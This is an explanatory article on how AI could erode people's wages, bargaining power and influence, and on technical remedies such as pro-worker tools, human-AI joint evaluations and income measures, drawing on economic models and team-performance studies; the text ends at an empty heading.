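# Technical measures against economic disempowerment from AI, and how far they could work

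## How people could lose their place in the economy, and where technology could act

Economic disempowerment is the loss of income, bargaining power and influence over the economy that people suffer when firms and governments no longer need their work. Machines have done this to single trades before, as power looms did to hand weavers. Artificial intelligence (AI) could do it to many trades at around the same time, because software that can write, calculate and plan competes with people across most office occupations. Proposed remedies include taxes and labour laws, as well as technical measures such as AI tools that make workers more useful instead of superfluous, software agents that bargain for one person, and meters that let a government see how much AI a firm uses.

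Income, bargaining power and influence usually go together, but a person can have one without the others. Bargaining power is the ability to get better terms by threatening to withhold something, as a nurse can by threatening to resign from a short-staffed hospital. Influence is people's say over what firms produce and what states do, and it comes from spending, striking and paying taxes as well as from voting. Someone living on generous government payments may have a good income but nothing to withhold and little say over next year's payments.

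### Why institutions might stop serving people they do not need

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in detail how these losses reinforce each other. They argue that economies and states satisfy human wants partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people. A firm needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so an institution that neglects people badly enough stops working. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it is hard to know how much it matters because no one has ever seen a large society without it.

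They begin with the United States, where consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP and the labour share, the fraction of national income that pays for work rather than going to owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Consumer spending depends on the labour share because most households need earnings from work to spend. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and what they want has less influence on what the economy produces. Workers also lose bargaining power, because an employer who can hire AI workers can wait out a strike.

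Governments that depended on their citizens for taxes and armies likewise had a reason to school them and grant them rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income, depend on their citizens less and can govern with less regard for them. Kulveit and colleagues expect states that live on taxes from AI profits to gradually do the same. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms, but their share of the economy and their influence over it shrink. In the worse one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is growing fast.

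Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar diagnosis by comparing AI with oil. Resource-rich states often neglect their people because their money comes from natural resources. The "intelligence curse" is that states and companies lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people once AI supplies the money. Drago and Laine call the process within companies "pyramid replacement". A firm first stops hiring juniors because an AI system does their work more cheaply. In their hypothetical example, the system costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee it replaces. The firm then lays off its existing juniors, and the cuts move up through management as the systems improve. Each step makes sense for a firm whose competitors are taking it.

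These arguments are based on incentives, and neither work measures the effect it predicts. Historical evidence supports the link between taxation and representation, but the objections start with the extrapolation that a rich democracy would stop serving voters who already have rights, courts and parties.

### Property, votes and the state that enforces them

People without jobs could still own assets and vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income, and humans own the capital. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied machines may push those wages down to running costs, and a government can tax anything above that at more than half and give the revenue to people. But the notes also point out that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, so human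 ownership alone would do little for everyone else. The likelier result is a few very powerful owners, with the rest of humanity dependent on them.

One of the paper's authors, called Jan in the discussion thread, replied that property rights hold because a state enforces them, and taxes reach people because a state collects the money and passes it on. Both protections therefore make people depend more on the state just when it needs them less. In practice, a saver who buys a fund of listed companies also shares in AI's gains only if the fund holds the companies that gain, and during a technological upheaval many of them may not be in it. A second participant gave the example that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three leading AI developers.

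The essayist answered that property already depends entirely on the state, so it is unclear what AI would change. This is a fair point, and the paper itself contains the best response to it. Kulveit and colleagues describe redistribution as shifting the burden. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes depends on them, so it has a reason to keep them productive. If it instead pays them out of AI revenue, they depend on the government, which gives it leverage over them even though the institution is formally the same.

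The rough notes also include a design meant to limit that dependence. The state would give everyone a sum raised from AI taxes, require them by law to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Recipients with no bargaining power are most exposed when a government decides each year whether to renew their payments, and this design would remove that decision. It would still need courts that protect small owners.

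### When automation raises wages and when it sinks them

Whether people will need such protection depends on how AI affects wages. Economists call a technology a complement to human work if it makes that work more valuable, and a substitute if it replaces the work. Most machines have been both, and wages in industrial countries rose for two centuries as machines spread.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how far that pattern can extend. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task humans can. Korinek and Suh divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they suggest measuring by the compute, or processing power, a machine needs for each task. Machines and people can both do the tasks below a certain threshold, which rises over time, but only people can do the tasks above it. The tasks complement one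 another, so a large amount of one is worth little without the others.

In this model, early automation raises wages. Machines make the easy tasks cheap and abundant, people concentrate on the remaining ones, and each hour spent there becomes more valuable. As automation continues, displaced workers crowd into too few tasks. Labour stops being scarce when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is the stock of capital and L the amount of labour. From then on, a worker earns only as much as a unit of capital does in the same task. With the model's starting values (K = 4.6, L = 1, and 61% of tasks already automated), this happens when 82% of tasks are automated, if capital does not grow.

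In an illustration with ten times as much capital as labour, wages rise faster and faster until machines do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% shortly afterwards. In this model, rising pay is therefore poor evidence that workers are safe.

Capital grows, however, and more capital moves the turning point further out, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. The outcome depends on how complex human work can get. If there is no upper limit, some tasks always remain for people, and how fast their share shrinks determines wages. With the model's parameter values, faster automation means faster wage growth as long as the human-only share of tasks shrinks by less than 9% a year. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth. Above 18%, wages collapse. If complexity has an upper limit, for instance because the brain's computing capacity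 is finite, machines reach it and wages collapse however much people save.

| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Path of wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | No upper limit on complexity; the human-only share shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Upper limit; machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise a little, then collapse before year 20, while output goes on to grow by 18% a year |
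| Aggressive AGI | Upper limit; machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Rapid automation at first, then a long tail of hard tasks | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 as capital catches up |

The 20 and 5 years come from a range that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. They are assumptions that the model does not test. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), an overview of the same four scenarios, identifies the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between them, but nobody has measured it.

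Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations, in reply to the common optimistic point that new technology has always created new jobs. For example, prompt engineering, the craft of writing instructions for AI systems, consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before chatbots. The blogger lydianottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, had hoped that people could keep ahead of the threshold by using AI to master ever more complex work, but gave up part of that hope after hearing the economist Phil Trammell's objection that high wages are themselves a reason to automate the work that earns them. The model leaves this out, because its threshold rises at a fixed speed whatever people earn. Adding it would make the business-as-usual line look less secure.

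Scarce materials further worsen the outlook for workers. If a fixed resource such as minerals has a 10% share of output, wages peak after about 10 years even in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

### The wage ceiling

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo starts where those scenarios end, assuming that AI can do all valuable work given enough compute and that compute keeps growing. His main result about pay follows from a comparison any employer could make.

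Suppose an AI system can do everything a certain job requires, equally well. Replacing one hour of the job takes *a* units of compute, and a unit costs *p*. An employer who pays a wage *w* above *a* × *p* can save money by switching. So can every other employer, and therefore nobody bids more:

w ≤ a × p

A more productive person is harder to replicate, which makes *a* larger. The formula does not include what the person needs to live on. It also sets no minimum, since pay can fall well below the ceiling if many people compete for the same work.

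Suppose an insurer pays claims handlers $30 an hour. Each settles 10 claims an hour, and each settled claim is worth $5 to the insurer. An AI system can then settle a claim just as well with 0.4 hours of processor time, at $3 per processor-hour. Replacing an hour of a handler's work takes 4 processor-hours and costs $12, so the insurer no longer has reason to pay a handler more than $12 an hour. If a better algorithm halves the processor time, that limit drops to $6, even though the handlers work as well as before.

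Scarce compute has the opposite effect. If other users bid the price of a processor-hour up to $9, the same replacement costs $36, so the insurer keeps its handlers, who cost $30.

A task that the AI cannot do changes the calculation much more. Suppose a tenth of a handler's time goes on a phone call that only a person can make, and the AI does everything else with nine tenths of the processor time. One handler can now make the calls for 100 claims an hour. Those claims are worth $500 to the insurer, and the compute for them costs $108 at the original price, so the insurer could pay the handler up to $392 an hour before losing money. Whether handlers are paid anything close to that depends on the number of claims. If it stays the same, the insurer needs only one handler in ten. The software complements that handler's work but substitutes for the other nine, who will offer to make the calls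 for less.

How fast a real ceiling falls depends on both *a*, which better algorithms lower, and *p*, which cheaper hardware lowers. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo, collect figures on each. The yearly gain in microprocessor performance per dollar shrank from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013. For language models, better algorithms between 2014 and 2023 were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware. Both language-model figures are for training, whereas the wage ceiling depends on the cost of running models, which has also been falling. They also cite a 2024 analysis of work that computer vision could already do, which found that human labour would stay cost-effective for decades even if automation costs halved every year. That analysis covers only one, older kind of AI, but it shows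 that AI may be able to do a job long before it is cheaper than human labour.

How suddenly pay falls also depends on whether compute or algorithms are limiting automation. If compute is the constraint, Restrepo finds that each occupation's pay changes gradually and people have time to change tasks. If algorithms are the constraint and compute is plentiful, pay can drop suddenly when someone automates the last task that a group of workers could do and machines could not.

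The cost of compute can cap wages even for work that AI doesn't do. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which an economy needs to keep growing (such as energy, logistics and science), from supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts or live performance. In his account, AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because it pays too little to be worth automating. If its wage rose above the cost of the compute needed to do it, firms would automate it too.

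The exception is work that people value because a human does it. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators pay to watch a person struggle, and no amount of compute can supply that. For such work, *a* in the formula becomes infinite and the ceiling disappears. Restrepo doubts that there is much work of this kind. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a tireless AI as skilled as the world's best therapists were available at any hour. A society could also choose to reserve some jobs for people, as it might with judges and priests. Korinek and Suh call these nostalgic jobs and show that enough of them can keep wages growing. They also calculate that slowing automation to the pace that is best for wages costs little at first, but eventually costs almost all the output that full automation would have produced.

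Restrepo proves that workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as before it, because they could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce as they used to. The proof fails if production also needs land or minerals, because the zone would have to compete for them. Thompson and colleagues also point out that his "before" is an economy with no automation by computers at all, while today's workers already benefit from a good deal of it. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage is 0.5 units of output with either no automation or full automation, and higher in between. Their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 today, so full automation could cut pay by nearly two thirds and still leave workers no worse off than they were before any automation.

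Meanwhile, labour's share of income goes to zero because wages have a ceiling while the economy keeps growing. Restrepo illustrates this by treating brains as computers. Each brain performs perhaps 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and he puts the capacity of all the world's machines at 10²¹, using a 2023 estimate. On those figures, eight billion brains still have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of the machines. He also cites an estimate that machines could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long run, which would make human work a negligible share of the total.

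### Three sources of income and the measures that act on them

A person's income has three parts:

y = wL + rK + T

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L* the hours worked, *r* the rate of return on the person's assets, *K* the value of those assets, and *T* the transfers received, such as a pension or a basic income. For most people today, *wL* is by far the largest of the three terms *wL*, *rK* and *T*. Each technical measure against economic disempowerment is meant to keep one of these terms from falling.

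Some technical measures act on labor income, *wL*. Engineers can design AI tools that leave people the tasks AI does badly, and labels can prove to buyers who care that a human made something. Both work by keeping people complementary to AI or by making compute a poor replacement for them. If AI becomes a full substitute for people in a line of work, the ceiling on wages binds there, and better tools do not raise it.

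Others aim to raise *rK* by giving people income that doesn't depend on their labour. This could come from payment for the data that trained an AI system, or from a personal model, an AI model trained on one worker's knowledge that the worker controls and can rent out. A personal model keeps its value only while other models cannot do the same thing more cheaply. An AI agent that invests for its owner is meant to raise *r*. One that negotiates pay could raise *w*, but if the employer has a full substitute for the worker, the substitute's cost sets the ceiling.

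*T* needs a source of money and a way to deliver it. Meters that record AI use could measure how much to tax, and a personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is a real and unique person, could stop one claimant from collecting many payments. People could also receive something other than cash. Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing its returns widely. A payment in company shares begins as *T* and becomes *K* once the recipient owns the shares, which changes who can take it away.

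The equation leaves out influence. Two people with the same *y* have different amounts of influence if one can sell her skill to twenty employers and the other depends on a ministry renewing a payment. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this difference. A measure can therefore support people's incomes without giving them any more influence.

A measure is technical if its effect comes from something people can build and test, such as a model, a protocol, secure hardware or a method of measurement. A law that taxes AI use is a policy, but the meter that counts the use is a technical measure. Engineers can test how often the meter fails, including when a firm tries to cheat it, before a legislature relies on it.

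## AI tools designed to raise the value of human work

The most direct way to protect wages is to build AI that assists workers instead of working without them. For example, a hospital can buy software that reads scans and issues reports by itself, or software that shows a radiologist what she may have missed. The same model could run both, so designers can choose how to divide the work between the software and the radiologist, and researchers can test how each choice affects the value of her work.

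### What counts as pro-worker AI

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. This is a demanding standard, because expertise earns good pay only while someone needs it and few people have it. In the United States, air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both direct traffic, but almost any able-bodied adult can learn the crossing guard's job in three days at most. A tool that lets anyone do a skilled job therefore lowers the job's pay, even though it makes the work easier.

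They divide technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: workers do the same tasks faster | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Up or down, depending on prices | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting: an existing machine gets better | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Unclear |
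| Automating: a machine takes over a task | A robot that installs cables | Down | No |
| Expertise-levelling: less expert workers can do an expert's task | A blood oximeter, which lets a medical technician take a reading that once needed a laboratory | Up for newcomers, often down for the experts | Unclear |
| Task-creating: people have new things to do | Fibre optics, which electricians had to learn to install | Up | Yes |

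A better tool does not guarantee better pay, because the price of the work can fall. If an electrician wires twice as many rooms a day but the price per room falls by 60%, she earns a fifth less. New tasks avoid this problem, at least at first, because few people have the expertise to do them yet. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940.

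Three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show how much depends on design. The Aviation Maintenance Automator uses head-mounted cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person through each repair, so airlines would have no reason to pay a certified mechanic's wage (the median was $79,000 in 2024). The Assistant advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run, fills in her paperwork and lets her practise on realistic faults, so that she can take on rarer problems. It also helps juniors do work that used to need a veteran, which veterans may not welcome. Liftoff is the only one of the three that fully meets the definition. It teaches aircraft mechanics to service spacecraft, a growing field with hardly any existing workers to undercut.

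Real tools are harder to classify. Schneider Electric, an electrical services company, built an assistant that compares photos and sensor data with records of past faults, suggests repairs and drafts maintenance reports. It reportedly halves the time engineers spend on a report. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for engineers and electricians, but they have no wage data, and the time saved could just as well let the company employ fewer engineers.

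Better evidence comes from a simpler tool, a chatbot that a Chinese delivery platform gave to couriers with hearing impairments in 2024. It turns the couriers' text into speech and their customers' speech into text. These couriers had been completing fewer orders and getting more bad reviews than others with similar experience. The chatbot closed the gap in reviews, and they then overtook the hearing couriers. By handling the spoken communication they could not, the chatbot made the rest of their work more valuable.

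How an employer uses a tool matters as much as its design. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Amazon Flex, the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, to an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with disabilities through their tasks. They guess that the two use much the same underlying technology. The cleaners' assistant already uses a camera to check whether a job is finished, so an employer who wanted tighter control would not need to add much.

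Anton Korinek, whose wage scenarios appeared in the previous section, suggests a different test in *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking article about his research with the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He asks four questions about an innovation. Does it make workers more productive or replace them? How much of the value it creates goes to labour rather than capital? How large is the market, and how much more do people buy when the price falls? Are the workers it affects well off or poor?

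The two tests can give different results for similar tools. One of Korinek's examples of labour-friendly AI is an augmented-reality device that guides less-skilled workers through complex tasks step by step, very similar to the Aviation Maintenance Automator. His fourth question counts a gain for low-paid workers in such a tool's favour, while Acemoglu and colleagues focus on the skilled workers whose expertise it makes common. Both views are defensible, but neither test measures how well the AI would do the job without a person.

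### Uplift and human contribution

Two measurements are easy to confuse here. Uplift is how much better a person performs with AI than without it, and human contribution is how much better the person and the AI perform together than the AI does alone:

uplift = (person with AI) − (person alone)

human contribution = (person with AI) − (AI alone)

Suppose a tax adviser answers 50 out of 100 questions correctly on her own. The AI alone gets 80 right, and the adviser using the AI gets 78. Her uplift is 78 − 50 = 28, which makes the tool look very successful. But her human contribution is 78 − 80 = −2, because she introduces two more errors into the AI's answers than she corrects.

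The two measurements always differ by the gap between the AI's score alone and the person's score alone, which is 30 points in this case. If a new model raises the AI's own score to 85 and the adviser still gets 78 with it, her uplift stays at 28 but her human contribution drops to −7. A company that tracks only uplift would not notice the drop.

A worker's pay depends on how much she adds to what the AI can do alone, because her employer can now run the AI without her. Suppose each right answer is worth $1 and the AI costs the same to run either way. If the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right alone but only 78 with her, the employer would lose $2 by using her even if she worked for free. If she and the AI together got 90 right, the employer could pay her up to $10 per hundred questions.

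There are two exceptions. If the law requires a qualified adviser to answer, the AI cannot be used alone, and she can claim a share of everything the pair produces. She may also keep her job with no human contribution in points if she costs less than the computing power needed to replace her. The cost of that computing power is the wage ceiling described earlier. A fair test would therefore give the AI alone the extra computing power that her wage could buy. In the earlier insurance example, with a wage of $30 an hour and a price of $3 per processor-hour, that is ten more processor-hours for every hour she works.

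### Tests that score the person and the AI together

Most benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, test AI working alone. Developers work to improve what they measure, so they get better at building AI that works without people. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposes "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together and receive a joint score.

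Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, a project page by the same researchers, explains how such a test works. The organisers decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the AI can each see and do, and how to score the result. They set a budget of *K* tokens (the units of text in which AI use is counted) and *L* minutes of human time. The score is then a function of both:

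Y = f(K, L)

The organisers run the test with the person alone, f(0, L), the AI alone, f(K, 0), and both together, f(K, L). The human's contribution is f(K, L) − f(K, 0), and the AI's is f(K, L) − f(0, L). The lab calls both differences "uplift", which makes it easy to advertise whichever looks better.

The same function gives the value of one more minute of human time, ∂f/∂L, which is closer to what an employer wants to know than the total. If an expert's first two minutes on a contract catch a serious error and the next twenty change nothing, the employer will pay well for two minutes and split the expert's day among many contracts. The firm then needs few experts, even though their contribution to each contract is high. A centaur evaluation that varied *L* would measure this, but the lab lists its own evaluations as still in preparation.

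*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) proposes a first test in software engineering. It would compare four ways of fixing real problems from open-source projects: a person alone, an AI alone, a person and an AI working at the same time, and a person and an AI taking turns. The researchers would record how many problems were fixed and how often people rightly accepted or overruled the AI. They would also test people without AI before and after, to see whether they had learned anything. This last measurement matters for bargaining power, because a worker who loses the skill has less to withhold in a negotiation.

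The obvious objection is that an automated benchmark runs overnight, while a human study needs participants, payment and often ethics approval. Kulveit and colleagues suggest screening models with automated tests, then with AI programs that imitate human users, and saving real participants for systems close to release. They accept that simulated users probably lack much of the fatigue, emotion and bias of real ones. People also differ in how well they work with AI, so a company could get a better score by recruiting better participants. *UpBench* (2025) takes a related approach with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The benchmark uses real labour-market tasks, and its design includes human feedback and the division of work between people and agents.

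If a leaderboard ranks models by joint score, a developer can win by making an AI so good that it needs no partner. Ranking them by human contribution instead would let a developer win by making the AI worse on its own. In the tax example, cutting the AI's own score from 80 to 60 while the pair still gets 78 would raise the human contribution from −2 to 18, but an employer would buy a rival model that scores 80. The pair's score should therefore be compared with that of the best AI available from any developer at the same cost.

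Some evidence suggests that designing an AI to work with people differs from designing it to perform well alone. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and colleagues in which the most accurate AI was not always the best teammate, because people struggled to predict when a complex model would be wrong. They also cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which AI feedback on people's own drafts brought non-experts closer to expert quality. When the AI wrote the drafts, however, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its text.

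### Leaving goals and judgement to people

Designers can also reserve part of the work for people. Drago and Laine suggest in *The Intelligence Curse* that agency consists of goals, awareness of the situation, planning, implementation and action. Developers tend to put all of these into a single AI agent. Drago and Laine prefer tools that do some of them and leave the rest to a person, who knows the local context and can handle exceptions. Their example is Cursor, a coding tool that left the programmer in charge. In 2025 they described it as the fastest-growing AI startup.

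The human role has been compared to that of a chief executive, who can be useful even though someone in the company is better at each thing she does. This holds only as long as her decisions improve the result. Once an AI makes those decisions better than she does, she keeps her position only if the owners or the law insist on it, and her income then depends on that right rather than on what she contributes.

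People might also do more if they could exchange information with AI faster. Drago and Laine mention augmented reality, which overlays information on what a worker sees, and brain-computer interfaces, which read signals directly from the brain. They want non-invasive interfaces because few people would agree to surgery.

Brain implants still convey language more slowly than speech. In 2023, Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford University used implanted electrodes to turn the attempted speech of a person with motor neurone disease into text at 62 words a minute, with about a quarter of the words wrong on a large vocabulary. At roughly one bit per letter, a common estimate for English, that is about 5 bits a second. Ordinary conversation runs at around 160 words a minute, or 13 bits a second. Such an implant can greatly help someone who cannot speak, but a healthy office worker would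 do better to talk to the AI. Sensors outside the skull pick up a weaker signal. Bandwidth is also probably not what limits human contribution at present, because people in experiments have more trouble recognising when the AI is wrong.

### What experiments with human-AI teams have found

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. They used a standard measure, Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of scores. At a *g* of 0.5, the average member of the better group scores higher than about 69% of the other group.

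People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) highlights two cases behind that average. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse by 0.54, which directly measures the human contribution. Most of these experiments used simple classifiers from before today's language models, so the numbers are now mainly of historical interest.

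The pattern has held for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read studies and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 420 peer-reviewed papers and 1,955 comparisons, almost none of them from the earlier one. People with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

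Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The rest can measure uplift but not human contribution. Research on whether AI helps people at work has therefore mostly left out the comparison an employer would make when considering whether to replace them. *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly reports finding no good data on what people and AI can do together.

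The figure of −0.35 probably slightly understates what people add to the AI's work. It compares each team with whichever partner did better alone, which was sometimes the person. A comparison with the AI alone would have given the teams an equal or better result. The automated method could also contain mistakes, since only 30 papers at each stage were checked by hand.

Teams in which the person and the AI handled different parts of the task had higher uplift and compared better with the stronger partner working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this is a correlation, and that experimenters may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to divide well. The finding still fits the idea of giving people the parts that AI does badly.

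#### When the AI does not know that it is wrong

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested that idea on 1,886 questions about general knowledge, long documents, facts and deception. They recruited more than 420 people online and compared them with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. On the questions kept for the final comparison, groups of people voting together got 49.9% right and the AI got 68.9%. A program then chose the human or AI answer to each question based on how confident each was. This combination got 69.3% right, 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone.

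The gain was small for two reasons. People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even choosing perfectly between their answers would have added no more than 8.9 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. The program also could not identify those questions, because the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

Xu and colleagues next selected the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. The uplift was therefore 9.9 points and the human contribution 0.6 points, or less than one question on a test of 122. Most of the improvement came from people accepting correct suggestions. Where the AI was wrong, the help made no statistically significant difference.

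Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about those where the AI was unsure. Compared with people working unaided, this raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts and 10 points on factual searches, but it did not help people spot deception. They suspect this is because the smaller questions covered the topic of a conversation but not whether someone in it was lying.

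A larger test suggests that people can contribute more than these methods draw out. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 questions in six areas relevant to AI safety. The AI alone answered 65.3% correctly, and groups of people working without AI correctly answered another 12.7%, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78.0%. In a separate comparison, pairing one of two leading models with people offered more room for improvement than pairing it with the other model. This is encouraging for human workers, because a firm's cheapest way to check one AI would be with another. But none of the methods consistently achieved the potential gain, and people who received AI help corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

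*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof by Peng and colleagues that a rule for combining human and AI answers cannot generally beat the better of the two if it uses only their overall accuracy. An employer who knows only that the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 50% of the time would do best to follow the AI. To gain from the person, the employer needs to know something about the particular case, for instance that it involves tax treaties, where the AI tends to fail and the person does not.

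#### Experiments in which people did contribute

In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people improved stock decisions made with a conventional planning algorithm and a language model. The algorithm made a recommendation, the model revised it, and the person made the final decision. Averaged over three stock problems, this chain scored 0.534, while the algorithm paired with only the person or only the model scored 0.484 at best. The gain of about 10% is very unlikely to be chance, and it means that the person contributed at least 0.05 points on average. The result shows that people can add value when working with a language model, but three stock problems are a narrow basis for predictions about other jobs.

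Practice may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 experiments, compared those that told people whether their decisions were right with those that did not. Teams that received both AI explanations and this feedback tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI working alone, while teams that received only explanations tended to do worse. People seem to need feedback to learn when an explanation is misleading. They rarely get it in laboratory sessions, whereas an accountant usually hears if a tax return was wrong. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well experienced workers perform with AI, although the evidence is tentative.

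The workers who contribute most alongside AI may not be those who did the job best before. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes a study by Riedl and Weidmann, who found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at working alone. The ability to infer what others think and know predicted the first but not the second. A firm that keeps only some of its staff after adopting AI might therefore keep different people from those it would have promoted earlier. Even if workers add value on average, an expert who spent years learning to do the job alone may lose out.

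### Would better tools delay replacement?

A tool that raises human contribution today may not do so for long. Drago and Laine accept that AI will probably outcompete people at most work eventually, and want to extend the period in which people still add value. During that time, firms and governments would still have an incentive to look after people, even without a law requiring it, and people could acquire savings, skills and a stake in the AI economy. Raymond Douglas, a co-author of both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the paper on evaluating teams, likewise wants developers to aim for AI that complements people. Korinek also sees steering AI in this direction as a way to give governments time to build other ways to share income.

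To estimate how much time there is to extend, Drago and Laine used measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. On the 2025 trend, they expected AI to need almost seven years to manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which implies that task length doubles about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months, which would cut the seven years to a little over four. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined software problems, and Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to manage vague work that depends on context.

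The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts working on such tools is worthwhile. In a post he describes as quick guesses, *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, he argues that companies already have huge incentives to make people who use AI more productive, so a few more supporters would add little. He also thinks this work speeds up AI capabilities in general and would see limited adoption in the wider economy, so it might hardly prolong the period in which people matter. He does not regard Cursor as a positive development. His own priorities include AI representatives, which would advise people and act for them.

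A simple calculation shows what the dispute depends on. If the team's score stays the same while the AI alone improves steadily, people keep a positive human contribution for

(team score − AI score) / (yearly gain of the AI alone)

years. Suppose the team scores 80 and the AI scores 60 and gains 10 points a year. People then have two years. A better tool that lifts the team to 90 gives them three. But if money and data from the tool also speed up the AI's progress to 15 points a year, they are back to two. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a better AI usually improves the team as well. The comparison still holds: a tool buys time only if it widens the gap proportionally more than it speeds up the AI. Nobody has measured that second effect for any tool.

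One set of experiments gives Greenblatt some indirect support. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* reports on professionals who were randomly assigned models trained with different amounts of compute. It attributes about 56% of the yearly reduction in task time to greater training compute, and the rest to a mixture of better algorithms, better software and users' own learning. If more than half of the gain comes from greater training compute, much of what helps workers today also brings their replacement closer. The remaining 44% leaves some room for tool design, but it also includes general algorithmic progress.

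#### Whether the market already does the work

Acemoglu and colleagues dispute the claim that markets reward these tools enough. Workers who are essential to a profitable product can often negotiate more than they would earn elsewhere, which gives managers a reason to make them replaceable even if output falls. For example, a worker might produce $100 an hour and earn $40, but be able to earn only $25 in another job. Replacing the worker with a machine that produces $70 an hour after costs raises the firm's share from $60 to $70, but total output falls from $100 to $95 once the worker takes the $25 job. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at tasks with unusually high pay.

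Separating uplift from human contribution resolves part of this disagreement. Greenblatt is probably right that the market rewards uplift, since buyers will readily pay for a tool that halves the time it takes to write a report. They have less reason to reward human contribution, because a buyer who depends on scarce, skilled people must share the gains with them. A charity or public research fund would therefore add little by paying for another productivity tool, and more by paying for better ways to detect when an AI is wrong or for tests that also measure the AI working alone.

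Rudolf Laine, replying to Greenblatt's post, was hopeful because technology depends so much on particular people and beliefs. He guessed that the race towards autonomous agents is about 50% due to culture and earlier choices, and pointed out that computer interfaces might be much worse if Steve Jobs had never lived. Another participant thought the success of very large models had made the path much harder to change, and that fully replacing the human, where it works, is nearly always worth more than a human-AI team. Both views are intuitions, but they lead to different predictions.

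#### What would settle it

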